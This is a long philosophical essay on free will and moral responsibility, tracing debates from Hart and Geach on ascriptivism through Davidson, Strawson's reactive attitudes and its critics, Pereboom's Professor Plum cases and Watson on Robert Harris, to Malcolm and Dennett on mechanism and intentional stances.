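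Geach objected that we do hundreds of things voluntarily every day, and that it would be absurdly solemn to talk of blame or excuses for most of them. To say that a woman stirred her tea on purpose is not to accuse her of anything. He also objected that people can blame someone for what they know he did not do voluntarily. In his story, a man fell out of a coconut palm and broke a bystander's neck, and the dead man's brother demanded blood for blood. The chief ordered the culprit to stand under the tree and invited the brother to climb up, fall off and break the culprit's neck. The brother declined, which showed that he knew the difference between a deliberate killing and an accident, even though his moral code did not distinguish them.

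Geach's best-known objection is that a sentence such as "Smith hit her deliberately" can follow "if" without ascribing responsibility to Smith. Someone who is sure of Smith's innocence, or who has no opinion, can say "If Smith hit her deliberately, he must pay". If we add the premise "Smith hit her deliberately", it follows that Smith must pay. The argument is valid only if "Smith hit her deliberately" means the same in both premises. Since the words do not ascribe responsibility in the first premise, their meaning in the second cannot consist in ascribing it. An ascriptivist could say that the words change their meaning after "if", but the argument would then equivocate and be invalid.

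Geach concluded that saying who did something is a causal description after all. Like Kelsen, he pointed to the link between the Greek words for "cause" and "responsible". But he did not want to bring back volitions. In his view, when a woman knowingly stirs her tea, she gives rise to one event, with no separate inner event before it. David Hume had held that a cause is one event that regularly precedes another. Geach thought his own view required a different account of causation, which he admitted he could not supply.

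Hart left the 1949 essay out of his collection *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), citing Geach and another critic, George Pitcher, and in a 1988 interview he called the ascription thesis wrong. Duarte d'Almeida thinks Hart conceded too easily, at least to Geach. Geach's argument about "if" refutes the inference from what people do with a sentence to what the sentence means, but Hart's essay also contained an argument from defeasibility, which does not depend on that inference.

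The argument from defeasibility has its own weakness. "This switch turns on the lamp" describes the switch, even though it is true only if the bulb hasn't blown, the power is on, the cable is intact, and so on, and nobody could complete the list. So an open-ended list of exceptions to "he did it" does not show that it isn't a description.

The idea of defeasibility has lasted much better than the ascription thesis. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, reports that readers objected to it less than to any other part of the essay, and defends its importance to the study of legal reasoning. He also thinks the ascription thesis was less mistaken than its critics supposed. Ogleznev (2018), in *The Frege–Geach Problem, Modus Ponens, and Legal Language*, uses the language of legal ascriptions to propose an answer to Geach, and *Meaning and Deeds* tries to revive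 ascriptivism. Duarte d'Almeida lists other philosophers who use responsibility to explain what an action is, rather than the reverse. They have to define responsibility broadly enough to cover stirring tea, perhaps as being open to the question of why one did it. This makes their view more plausible, but it also makes responsibility less closely tied to blame.

Hart's later work on excuses did not depend on the thesis. In an essay for the 1958 collection *Determinism and Freedom*, he considered the suggestion that scientific laws may govern human conduct, including decisions and desires, and that the distinction between people with and without excuses would then lose its importance. Hart compared excuses with the conditions that make a will or a contract invalid. The law does not enforce a will made under duress, so that people's choices determine what happens to their property. It can similarly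 excuse accidents so that people's choices determine whether they are punished. Both policies would still make sense if every choice had causes. This is a good reason to keep excuses, and it supports the middle claim as far as legal liability goes. But it shows only that a system with excuses serves people better than one without them, and someone can accept that while doubting that anybody deserves to suffer.

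### The driver's raised arm

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an act is intentional if we can ask "why?" about it in the sense that calls for a reason. She also pointed out that an act may be intentional under one description and not under another. For example, a nurse may intentionally inject a drug without intentionally giving an overdose, even though the injection is an overdose.

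In *Free Action* (1961), the American philosopher A. I. Melden used this approach to argue that reasons cannot be causes. Suppose a driver raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden thought that if wanting to raise his arm caused it to go up, we should be able to identify the want and the movement separately, as we can identify a spark without mentioning the explosion it causes. But we can identify the want only as a want to raise his arm. The connection between the want and the movement is therefore logical, and Melden concluded that it is not causal. On his view, when the driver gives his reason, he helps us see the movement as a signal and does not report an earlier event. Melden also feared that a causal account would leave the driver out, describing only a series of happenings of which he was the helpless victim.

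Nerves and muscles raise the driver's arm, and they have causes of their own. If his reason is not among those causes, why does his arm go up just when he has a reason to signal? Von Wright (1985), a Finnish philosopher who succeeded Wittgenstein at Cambridge, called this the Problem of Congruence. He believed that once we state the question clearly, we will see that there is nothing to answer. Others have found this hard to accept, because the match between reason and movement looks as miraculous as the match Pereboom doubted between Kant's two selves. *Two Orders of Things* (2017), a paper about Wittgenstein's distinction between reasons and causes, sets out the opposing thought that reasons must cause our movements if we are to act on them at all.

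### Acting on one reason and not another

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, defended this thought in his 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. He observed that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a nurse injects a large dose of morphine into a dying patient who is in severe pain and has left her money. She wants to relieve his pain and believes the morphine will do so, and she also wants the money and believes the morphine will bring it sooner. Either want, with its matching belief, would make the injection intelligible, but she may have acted only out of mercy or only out of greed. Davidson held that she acted on whichever reason caused her to give the injection. He argued that if the "because" in "she did it because she wanted to relieve his pain" is not causal, we need another account of what it means, and he did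 not think anyone had provided one.

The nurse's general pattern of behaviour is good evidence of her motive, but it does not settle the matter. We could ask whether she would have given the morphine if the patient had been free of pain, or if he had left his money to someone else. Perhaps she would have killed him for the money if he had not been in pain, but forgot about it when she saw him suffering and acted out of mercy. Nor can we always rely on what she tells us, since she may deceive herself about her motives. Davidson's argument is not a proof, but it is a difficult challenge to meet. *Two Orders of Things* describes causalism about reasons as the current orthodoxy in the philosophy of action.

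Davidson also replied to Melden that logical connections hold between descriptions, whereas causal connections hold between events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but something did cause the fire, and we could also describe it as, say, the dropping of a match. Similarly, we may have to mention the driver's arm to describe his want, but the want could still be one of the causes of the arm's going up. Davidson denied that such causes make the driver a helpless victim, since they are what make a movement something he does. They are states and changes within him, not acts that he must perform first, so Ryle's regress does not arise.

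Much of what Wittgenstein said about "why" is compatible with this. A colleague who asks whether relieving pain was a good enough reason for such a large dose is evaluating the nurse's reason, as a teacher checks a calculation, and experiments cannot do that. His view that a statement of one's reason is never a hypothesis is harder to accept, because the nurse's claim that she acted out of mercy might be false, and a search of her messages might give her colleagues grounds to doubt it.

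### One event under two descriptions

Causes seem to require laws, and no known law links wanting money to injecting morphine. Davidson replied in 1963 that we often know one event caused another without knowing a law stated in the terms we use for them. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. No law links events reported on those pages. Any law that covers the two events will be stated in other terms, such as air pressure and wind speed.

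In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson developed this into a general theory. He accepted that mental events cause physical ones, and that wherever there is causation there is a strict law, meaning one without exceptions, but he denied that there are any strict laws in psychological terms. To make these claims consistent, he proposed that every mental event is also a physical event. On this view, the nurse's noticing that her patient is in pain is some event in her brain, and a strict law connects it with the movement of her hand only when it is described in physical terms.

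Davidson thought there could be no strict psychological laws because of how we ascribe beliefs and wants. If a man takes an umbrella on a sunny day, we may suppose that he expects rain, wants shade, or is returning it to a friend. We choose the explanation that makes the best sense of everything else he says and does, which requires us to assume that he is fairly rational. Physicists make no such assumption about air pressure. Davidson concluded that no strict law could connect mental and physical descriptions. He presented the theory as a way of reconciling freedom with causal determination, a problem he took from Kant. His solution required only two descriptions of one event, rather than the two selves Kant seemed to need.

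Critics, notably Jaegwon Kim, later objected that Davidson's view gives reasons too small a causal role. If strict physical laws account for the movement of the nurse's hand, it may seem to make no difference that the event in her brain was also a merciful thought. Davidson replied that an event has the same effects however we describe it. But the difference between mercy and greed was supposed to explain why she acted, and his critics asked how it could if only the physical features of her brain appear in the laws.

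If Davidson's theory is right, the weak claim that the two questions differ in meaning and purpose is well supported. Someone could know every physical fact about the injection without having described it as an act of mercy, and would still have to ask whether mercy justified it. The theory also gives some support to the middle claim, since it explains how an act can have causes and still be the nurse's own. But it doesn't answer the Consequence Argument. If the strict physical laws are deterministic, they and the distant past fix the movement of her hand, and in Davidson's view that movement and her giving the injection are the same event. The absence of strict psychological laws gives her no more control over it.

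The strong claim fails because a discovery about causes could change what we should blame someone for. Whether the nurse was caring for her patient or murdering him depends on which reason caused the injection. Even knowing which reason it was may not be enough to settle blame. In a 1973 essay, Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. He realises he could let go, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused the death, but he did not kill the man intentionally. To judge him fairly, we would have to know how the thought caused his grip to loosen.

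## Strawson's defence of blame in 1962 and its critics

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963), first given as a lecture in May 1962, bases a theory of responsibility on feelings such as the resentment a dead man's family would have towards a climber who let go of him on purpose. Strawson hoped to reconcile two groups of philosophers. Those he called optimists held that blame and punishment would make sense even if determinism were true, because these practices help to control how people behave. Those he called pessimists replied that a wrongdoer must deserve his punishment, and that nobody deserves anything unless determinism is false. Strawson, who said he did not know exactly what determinism was, agreed with the pessimists that the optimists had left something out, but he thought it was resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings rather than a will free from causes.

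### From a trodden hand to determinism

Strawson's argument has five steps:

1. People resent the attitude that an act shows, and not only the injury. If a man treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt far more. People expect some goodwill from one another, and they feel resentment when someone seems to withhold it.
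2. An excuse shows that there was no ill will. If the woman learns that someone pushed the man, she has no reason to resent him for her injury. She still expects goodwill from him, and would resent it if he laughed at her.
3. An exemption shows that the person cannot take part in ordinary adult relationships. A two-year-old who stamps on her hand in a rage may well mean to hurt her, and "He's only a child" does not deny it. It gives her a reason not to demand of him what she demands of adults. The same applies to someone with severe delusions.
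4. Determinism implies neither an excuse nor an exemption. Even if earlier events determine everything people do, it does not follow that they never mean any harm, or that they are all deluded or all children.
5. The practice of holding people responsible neither needs nor permits a justification from outside. We can ask whether resentment is fair in a particular case, and excuses and exemptions help us to answer. But we cannot seriously ask whether to stop resenting and thanking people altogether, because a readiness to do so is part of living with them.

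When we exempt people, we tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude and treat them as something to manage, train, cure or avoid. We can fight such a person but not quarrel with him. In the participant attitude, we deal with someone as a person we can resent, thank or forgive. We can also take the objective attitude to ordinary adults, as a husband might when he is too tired to argue with his wife and starts to wonder how to handle her. Strawson thought that nobody could keep this up for long, and that believing in determinism would not lead anyone to take the objective attitude to everybody.

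Growing up provides good evidence for the fourth step. Parents gradually move from merely training a child to blaming him in earnest, but they don't suppose that fewer of his acts have determining causes. Similarly, a psychoanalyst suspends ordinary blame while she helps a patient to act on conscious purposes instead of unconscious ones. If she succeeds, she can start to treat him as responsible, though neither of them need think that his behaviour no longer has causes. So people do not seem to exempt someone from blame because his behaviour is determined.

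This argument supports the middle claim but not the strong claim, because whether someone pushed the man is a question about what caused the injury. Strawson also accepted that psychologists had given people good reason to distrust some of their own indignation, which may conceal self-deception or cruelty. He denied only that a completely general thesis about causes could discredit all of it.

The fifth step is harder to accept, because an attitude we cannot give up may still be unreasonable, as when someone cannot stop fearing harmless spiders. Strawson compared resentment with induction, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. As David Hume showed, we cannot justify induction without relying on it, yet we all go on using it, and we can still criticise particular predictions. But resentment does not seem as indispensable as induction, since some people train themselves to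 resent very little and nobody has given up induction.

Strawson had a second answer to the question of whether it would be rational to give up these attitudes. He said that if we could choose, we should ask whether human life would be richer or poorer without them, and the truth of determinism would not affect the answer. This sounds like the optimists' appeal to good effects, and McGeer (2014) reads his position as openly consequentialist, in that it partly depends on what blame achieves. If she is right, the practice has an outside justification after all. A pessimist will object that a practice can enrich most people's lives and still be unfair to the people it punishes.

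### Whether determinism would exempt everyone

Incompatibilists can agree that people exempt others from blame without thinking about determinism, and still ask what makes an exemption fair. Suppose we exempt a man with a severe compulsion because he could not have done otherwise. If determinism implies that nobody could ever have done otherwise, consistency requires us to exempt everyone, whether or not we had noticed the implication. R. Jay Wallace examined this argument, which he called the generalisation strategy, in his 1994 book *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*.

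Strawson quickly dismissed the possibility that determinism would exempt everyone from blame, because no consistent theory could imply that everyone is abnormal. But rarity is not why we exempt two-year-olds. If a poison in the water supply gave every adult in a town severe delusions, delusions would be normal there, but it would still be pointless to resent anyone. Russell (2017), in *Compatibilist-Fatalism*, therefore thinks that Strawson's theory is incomplete, because it doesn't explain what makes someone a suitable object of moral feelings. An incompatibilist can still say that only people whose choices are independent of earlier causes are suitable.

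Wallace, a compatibilist, offered a different explanation. He held that it is fair to blame people who have "powers of reflective self-control", meaning that they can understand moral reasons and govern their actions by them. Toddlers and people with severe delusions lack these powers, but most adults have them, and would have them even in a deterministic world. He also argued that ordinary excuses do not depend on the idea that the person could not have done otherwise. We excuse a man who was pushed because he did nothing wrong, and we would still excuse him if he had been free to fall in another direction.

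An incompatibilist can reply that having a power is different from being able to use it at a given moment. The nurse who gave the overdose can read labels, just as a sleeping pianist can play the piano. But if earlier events determined that she would misread this label, is it fair to blame her for not using her ability? Wallace thought it was, because our usual reasons for exempting people imply only that responsibility requires the general power. He seems to be right about those reasons. So incompatibilists cannot claim that exempting a child already commits us to their view. They need an independent argument, such as the Consequence Argument.

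In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Pamela Hieronymi offers another defence of Strawson's quick dismissal, arguing that it depends on a picture of moral demands and relationships that most readers have missed. One can develop the thought by supposing that people fit their demands to what others are ordinarily like. Nobody resents a friend for forgetting most of their conversations, because everyone forgets most conversations. If everybody's memory got worse, people would demand less of one another rather than conclude that everyone was exempt. This is plausible for small changes, but less so for the town with the poisoned water, where people could not make demands at all.

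### Nagel's view from outside

Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there is no firm boundary between criticising blame from inside the practice and criticising it from outside. Suppose a man shouts at a shop assistant, who then learns that he has not slept for two nights, that his employer has threatened to dismiss him, and that he inherited his father's temper. Each time, she steps back from her anger and asks what led to the shouting, as fairness seems to require. If she continues, she will eventually see the man and everything he does as part of the course of nature, and blaming him will seem as senseless as blaming a storm. She can reach this view without a theory of determinism, by continuing the search for excuses that she began within the practice of blame.

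Strawson's defenders can reply that learning more about causes is not the same as finding more excuses. The assistant was asking whether the man showed her contempt and whether he could have been expected to control himself. Lack of sleep matters because it affects the answers. When she comes to see him as part of the course of nature, she has stopped asking these questions and has not answered them in his favour, since natural events are neither innocent nor guilty. Strawson argued similarly in 1985 that we can describe people from either standpoint and that neither is uniquely correct. Jürgen Habermas later relied on a similar participant perspective in replying to neuroscientists.

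This answers Nagel if the problem is only that the man disappears from view among the causes. As with the nurse, we can say that his deciding to shout was among those causes. But Nagel was also troubled that the man's temper and everything else that led him to shout ultimately came from outside him, which the assistant seems to learn along the way. This seems to bear on her original question, but showing that it does requires an argument that people are responsible for what they do only if they are responsible for its sources.

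### Responsibility for one's own character

Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, gave such an argument. *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism* (Smilansky 2025) quotes a short version from 1994. Galen Strawson argues that nothing can be the cause of itself, and that to be truly responsible for what one does, one would have to be the cause of oneself, at least in certain crucial mental respects. He concludes that nothing can be truly responsible for what it does.

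A longer version of the argument makes the second premise more persuasive. A miser walks past a beggar because of his character. To be truly responsible for walking past, he would have to be responsible for being a miser. Having become a miser doesn't make him responsible for being one, just as having grown tall doesn't make him responsible for his height. He would have to have chosen to be a miser, and preferences he already had would have led him to that choice. To be responsible for the choice, he would have to be responsible for those preferences, and so on back to his infancy, when he made no choices.

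Unlike the Consequence Argument, this one does not assume determinism. If a random event in the miser's brain gave him some of his preferences, he did not choose those either. People who accept such a conclusion often call themselves hard incompatibilists. As Tamler Sommers explains in *More Work for Hard Incompatibilism* (2009), they hold that no one is blameworthy, whether or not determinism is true.

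Compatibilists usually reject the second premise. We hold an arsonist responsible for a fire without holding him responsible for the oxygen, so someone can be responsible for a result without being responsible for everything that produced it. Galen Strawson can reply that a man's character is not like oxygen, because it explains why he lit the match. But it is strange to demand that he should have chosen his character, since someone who had to choose all her desires and values at once would have nothing to base the choice on. Nagel himself had suggested in 1970 that there could be no personal choice unless people were subject to some constraints they had not chosen. If he was right, a self-made person would be no freer than the miser, and it is unclear why fairness should require people to be self-made.

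Much depends on what "truly responsible" means. Galen Strawson meant the kind of responsibility that could make it just to torment some people in hell and reward others in heaven. Many people would agree that nobody should suffer for ever because of a character he did not choose. But the miser's sister may only want him to explain why he gave nothing and to feel ashamed, and it seems a poor reply to tell her that he did not create himself.

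### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom argues that determinism rules out desert, without claiming that people would have to create themselves to deserve blame. Since the 1990s he has defended this argument with four cases in which Professor Plum murders someone for selfish reasons. In all four, Plum meets the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. He does not act from compulsion, approves of the desire that moves him, would have refrained if he had seen strong enough reasons to, and can understand moral reasons.

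In the first case, neuroscientists who can control Plum's brain remotely press a button just before he considers the murder, making him reason selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly in most situations, including this one. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, nobody has interfered with him, but determinism is true, and ordinary causes have made him equally selfish.

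Most people are reluctant to blame Plum in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is important enough to make Plum responsible, so he is not responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does in every case. This challenges Strawson more seriously than an abstract principle would, because it starts from the kind of judgement Strawson thought we should rely on.

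One reply is that the cases differ in a way that matters. Other people have shaped Plum in the first three cases, using scientific equipment in the first two. Perhaps he is not responsible because he is carrying out somebody else's plan, as in Wittgenstein's case of the crank machine. Pereboom responds by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance and has the same effects on Plum. It seems no fairer to blame him for what a machine makes him do by accident. A compatibilist could instead say that frequent interference leaves Plum with no stable character of his own, but this does not distinguish the second case from the third.

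Michael McKenna suggests taking the cases in the opposite order. Most people would blame a selfish murderer with an ordinary upbringing, and learning that his choices had causes would not obviously change their minds. If the differences between the cases do not matter, Plum is responsible in the first case too. If we find this hard to believe, it may be because we are not really imagining that Plum thinks clearly and understands that murder is wrong while the neuroscientists press their buttons.

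Pereboom can object that we should not begin by assuming that Plum is responsible in the fourth case, since that is what the dispute is about. McKenna needs only the weaker claim that Plum's responsibility in the fourth case is an open question. If it is, it is also open in the first case, provided that Plum really has all the capacities of an ordinary adult. So the series shows that Plum is probably responsible in all four cases or in none, but not which. Compatibilists still face a difficulty, because they have to say either that one of the differences between the cases matters or that someone can deserve to suffer for a decision that other people produced in him by pressing a button.

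### The childhood of Robert Harris

The third case resembles real ones, such as that of Robert Harris, who murdered two sixteen-year-old boys in California in July 1978. Watson (2012) discusses him in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French translation of an essay he published in English in 1987. Harris wanted a car for a bank robbery and found the boys eating lunch in one outside a fast-food restaurant. He made them drive to a canyon, promised not to hurt them, and shot them as they walked away. About fifteen minutes later he ate one of their hamburgers and mocked his younger brother for feeling too sick to eat. He thought it would be funny to dress up as policemen and tell the parents that their sons were dead. Other prisoners on death row disliked him so much that they planned a party for the day of his execution.

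Watson wanted to explain why Strawson exempts some people from resentment. Lack of ill will can't be the reason, because a child can be spiteful and a psychotic man can be hostile. Watson suggested that to resent someone is to address a moral demand to him, even if one never expresses it, and that such a demand is pointless if he can't understand it. This explains, without appealing to determinism or to the effects of blame, why we exempt small children even though blaming them may have excellent effects.

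If we can address demands only to people who might take them seriously, as this suggestion holds, then oddly, the more completely someone rejects morality, the less sense it makes to blame him. Extreme evil would exempt people like Harris from blame. Michael McKenna defends Strawson against this charge in *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998). One can answer it by distinguishing understanding a demand from accepting it. As Watson pointed out, nobody can flout a demand without understanding it, and Harris's joke about the parents suggests that he knew what the news would mean to them.

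But this makes Harris's responsibility depend on facts about his mind. He may have known that murder upset people, as one might know the customs of a foreign country, but been unable to see why that was a reason not to commit it. Watson quotes the philosopher Lawrence Stern, who held that when we disapprove of someone, we normally believe he shares our principles or could come to share them. Whether Harris could have come to share them is partly a question for psychologists. If they had found that he could not, the case for exempting him would have been much stronger.

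Harris's childhood complicates matters further. His father had kicked his mother in the stomach while she was pregnant, and Harris was born prematurely. His father beat him, and his mother came to blame him for her unhappiness and rejected him when he wanted affection. At fifteen he went to a federal youth prison for stealing a car, where other inmates raped him. One of his sisters remembered him as a sensitive boy who cried over the film *Bambi*.

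Most people who learn about Harris's terrible childhood feel sorry for him but are still appalled by him. His childhood does not excuse him in Strawson's sense, because he still meant to kill the boys. It doesn't clearly exempt him either, since many people with terrible childhoods can take part in ordinary relationships. An incompatibilist has a simple explanation, that we respond to his childhood because it shows us what caused his cruelty. Watson doubted this, because people who hear the story tend to think "no wonder", not that Harris had to do what he did. They see his cruelty as an intelligible response to other people's cruelty, so they see him as a victim as well as a murderer.

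We can test the incompatibilist's explanation by imagining a second murderer, whose cruelty came from a rare combination of genes and a happy, indulgent upbringing. We would know the causes of his cruelty too, but most people would probably feel much less sympathy for him than for Harris. This suggests that people sympathise with Harris because he suffered, and not merely because his cruelty had causes. The incompatibilist might say that both men were equally unlucky in their characters, and that Harris's story only makes the bad luck easier to imagine. That may be so, but it is a claim about how people ought to respond, and the sympathy they actually feel for Harris is not much evidence for it.

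Watson also noticed that stories like this make people think about themselves. A reader may wonder whether she would have become a murderer if she had grown up as Harris did, and feel less entitled to condemn him. Robert H. Wallace, not the Wallace who wrote the 1994 book, describes this as a threat to her "standing" to blame. Standing is different from desert, because a burglar has no standing to reproach another burglar, who may still deserve the reproach. So even if luck deprives everyone of the standing to blame Harris, he may still be responsible.

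Strawson has more difficulty relying on this distinction than most philosophers would, because he thought we can understand responsibility only through our emotional responses, and in this case they conflict. Robert H. Wallace adds that anyone's history can explain what he does, so the conflict could arise whenever we blame someone. If there were an independent fact about whether Harris deserved blame, we could ask which response was correct. But Strawson can appeal only to the standards people already use in resenting and excusing one another, and these do not seem to settle which response is correct.

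Watson ended by considering Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who tried not to hate their oppressors but still confronted them and demanded that they change, rather than treating them merely as obstacles to manage. Their example suggests that people can keep the participant attitude while giving up the wish to see wrongdoers suffer, which Strawson had treated as part of the same web of feelings. Pereboom's moral protest is a similar proposal.

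### Promises, consent and gratitude

Philosophers dispute whether the participant attitude could survive without desert. Coates argues in *Hard Incompatibilism and the Participant Attitude* (2018) that if hard incompatibilism is true, we cannot make sense of the obligation to keep a promise, the significance of consent, or the wrongness of interfering with people for their own good. Because all three are central to our relationships, he concludes that hard incompatibilists would have to revise those relationships radically.

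Promising and consent might depend on the same kind of control as blame. A promise made at gunpoint is not binding, and a heavily sedated patient cannot consent to surgery. These exceptions closely resemble excuses and exemptions from blame. If nobody has enough control over their actions to deserve blame, then perhaps nobody has enough to make a binding promise or to make an operation permissible by agreeing to it. And if a patient's refusal has no special authority, it is hard to say why doctors who know what is best for her should not treat her against her will.

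Hard incompatibilists can reply that consent requires less control than desert does. A patient consents if she understands the operation and nobody forces or deceives her, which may be true even if earlier events determined that she would agree. It is reasonable to require more control for desert, because saying that she deserves to suffer exposes her to harm, whereas we give weight to her consent to protect her from other people. Even if this reply fails, Coates's argument would show that hard incompatibilism has unwelcome consequences, not that it is false. The argument still matters, because Strawson thought we should weigh gains and losses of this kind if we could choose whether to give up blame.

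Smilansky takes the losses seriously but does not think they settle the dispute in the compatibilists' favour. He assumes that nobody has libertarian free will, the kind that requires choices not determined by earlier causes, and argues that compatibilists and their opponents are both partly right, a position he calls compatibility dualism. In his view, the two sides hardly disagree about the facts. Suppose a man chooses schnitzel over spaghetti. Both sides accept that he would have had spaghetti if he had preferred it, and both can accept that he would have chosen schnitzel again if he and the world had been exactly the same. They disagree about which of these facts matters for responsibility, which Smilansky considers a mostly ethical question. If he is right, a complete physical explanation of the man's choice would not answer that question, as defenders of the two-questions view maintain.

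The compatibilist half of Smilansky's position rests on differences in control that nobody could sensibly ignore. It would be monstrous to punish a one-year-old for waking his parents at night to demand milk, but reasonable to be annoyed with a seventeen-year-old who did the same. A woman who washes her hands dozens of times an hour becomes freer if therapy cures her, even if determinism is true and the therapy is just another cause. Smilansky thinks we owe it to people to take such differences seriously, because treating them as responsible is part of respecting them.

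The other half of Smilansky's position concerns a man who loses the best years of his life in prison. He is sane and intelligent, planned his crime carefully, and has no excuse, so compatibilists regard him as a clear example of someone who deserves punishment. Yet given what he was like and the situation he was in, he was always going to commit the crime and end up in prison. Smilansky thinks there is a real injustice in this, although the man has less to complain of than someone framed by the police. He concludes that we should still punish the man but judge him less harshly.

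Smilansky rejects proposals to do without desert. Pereboom and others have compared imprisonment with quarantine, in which we confine people because they are dangerous and not because they deserve it. Smilansky argues that if no prisoner deserves to be there, we ought to compensate all of them with very comfortable conditions, which he calls "funishment". But comfortable prisons would deter fewer people, so more people would commit crimes and lose their freedom. He also fears that if everyone is equally innocent, officials will have less reason to worry about convicting the wrong person and will gradually accept weaker evidence. Gratitude would suffer too, since even people who had devoted their lives to others would not deserve thanks.

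Defenders of quarantine, including Pereboom, have answered the argument about funishment. They can say that prisoners, like patients in quarantine, are owed decent treatment but not luxury. The worry about weaker evidence is also not decisive, because locking up a harmless person does nothing to protect the public. The worry is stronger when the authorities think that someone is dangerous but can't prove that he has done anything.

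An early reviewer called Smilansky's dualism "double-think". The charge seems unfair if desert is a matter of degree, since a guilty prisoner can deserve punishment more than an innocent man does, but less than he would if he had somehow created his own character. But a judge who accepts this still has to decide how many years to give him, and Smilansky tells her little beyond to be more lenient.

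## Physical and psychological levels of description, from Dennett to List

Strawson thought that people would still bear one another good or ill will even if earlier physical events determined everything they did. But in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), the American philosopher Norman Malcolm argued that if a complete account of our nerves and muscles were true, nobody would ever intend anything, including to help or harm others.

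### The hat on the roof

Malcolm imagined a theory that explains every movement of a human body by earlier states of its nervous system, except when something outside pushes or pulls it. The theory would not mention wants or intentions. He used "mechanism" for the claim that some such theory is true. Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to fetch it. We would normally say he climbed because he wanted his hat and believed he needed the ladder to reach it. A neuroscientist with the complete theory would explain the same movements by the firing of neurons.

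Melden had held that these explanations cannot conflict, because one is about an action and the other about a movement. Malcolm disagreed. He reasoned that if the state of the man's neurons was enough to send him up the ladder, the man would have gone up in exactly the same way without wanting his hat. It would then be false that he climbed because he wanted his hat.

Malcolm concluded from this that if mechanism is true, nobody wants, intends or believes anything. It is part of the meaning of "want", he argued, that someone who wants his hat, and knows he must climb a ladder to get it, will climb unless something such as a fear of heights stops him. Creatures whose wants never affected their movements would therefore not really have wants. He added that nobody could consistently say that mechanism is true, because saying something is an intentional act. Malcolm granted that this did not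 prove mechanism false. In a postscript, he admitted that he had not really proved that the two explanations exclude each other, and he hoped that someone would convincingly defend their compatibility.

The weak step is the claim that the man would have climbed even if he had not wanted his hat. The exact motions of the molecules in a hot stove are enough to burn a cook's hand, but it doesn't follow that the stove would have burnt her if it had been cold, since its molecules would then have been moving differently. Similarly, if the man had not wanted his hat, his brain would presumably have been in a different state, and he might have stayed on the ground.

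Malcolm anticipated replies of this kind and attacked the theories behind them. He thought it made no sense to identify an intention with a brain state. He argued that if a brain state merely caused both the intention and the climb, we could conceive of people who always did the opposite of what they intended. But the reply needs only the weaker claim that people cannot differ in what they want unless they also differ physically, and Malcolm did not show that this claim is false.

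### Three ways to predict a chess move

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett answered Malcolm in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), which also appears in Dennett's collection *Brainstorms* (1981). He argued that we can explain one system in several ways, depending on what we assume about it. His example was a chess-playing computer. An opponent who wants to predict its next move can adopt any of three "stances":

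- From the physical stance, she uses the actual state of the machine and the laws of nature. She could in principle trace the electricity through the circuits until a move came out. In practice, people use this stance mostly for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the computer isn't plugged in.
- From the design stance, she assumes that the computer works as its designers intended, and works out the move from its program.
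- From the intentional stance, she assumes that the computer is rational. She asks which move would be best, given the position on the board and the aim of winning, and expects it to make that one.

The intentional stance is usually the only practical one when playing against a good program. A sensible player begins by assuming that her opponent will play perfectly, then allows for any weaknesses she discovers. Dennett called anything whose behaviour we can predict this way an "intentional system", whether or not it really has beliefs.

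Dennett thought people mistakenly suppose that the physical stance rules out the intentional one. A physical prediction assumes neither that the system is rational nor that it is irrational. Suppose someone drops a calculator and wonders whether it will still give 108 for 18 times 6. An engineer could examine the circuits and predict the answer without assuming that the machine can multiply. If it displays 108, the circuits made it do so, and the answer is still correct. Similarly, a complete account of a man's neurons would leave it open whether climbing a ladder was a reasonable way to get his hat.

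Simple examples make it easy to assume, mistakenly, that a physical explanation of behaviour rules out reasons. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, the explanation is so short that it leaves no room for the patient's reasons. Dennett also discussed a wasp whose apparently intelligent behaviour turns out to be a rigid routine once an experimenter interferes with it. An engineer could add routines to cope with each new interference, but some situation would always defeat them. If human beings are finite mechanisms, some situation would defeat them too, but this means only that they are imperfectly rational. Unlike the explanation of a knee jerk, a twenty-volume explanation of a man's behaviour would not show that he acted without reasons.

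Dennett allowed that physical predictions sometimes override intentional ones. A colleague who assumes a nurse is rational will expect her to read the label, but a doctor who sees her starting to have a seizure will not. So the physical and intentional stances are compatible in general, but a physical discovery can show that an explanation in terms of reasons is wrong.

### Persuading and tampering

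Dennett held that we can take a moral stance towards something only if we can take the intentional stance towards it. To blame someone, we need to say what he believed and was trying to do, and nobody can find either in a list of the positions of his molecules. But the intentional stance does not commit us to blame. A hunter may track a tiger by working out what it has noticed and wants, without thinking that he owes it anything. Dennett thought Strawson had confused this kind of understanding with moral concern, because the participant attitude includes both. In The MIT Press Reader's *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, he described the chess computer Deep Blue as an intentional system that could do nothing blameworthy, since it could only make chess moves and could not even think of cheating.

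Dennett argued that arguments have causes and effects too, in reply to the common claim that one can argue with a reason but not with a causal chain. A spoken argument moves air and vibrates eardrums, and in the right sort of listener it changes what happens next. So even if causes determined that a man would rob a bank, it doesn't follow that his sister could not have talked him out of it, because the causes would have been different if she had tried.

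This suggested a test of responsibility, which is whether the causes of an act affected the agent as information or by "short-circuit", bypassing his ability to respond to reasons. If someone creeps up behind you and shouts "Flinch, please!", you flinch, but you are not complying with a request. The middle claim is that having causes does not by itself excuse an act, and the test helps identify which causes do. The light from the label gave the nurse information she could have used, whereas a seizure would have moved her hand without informing her of anything.

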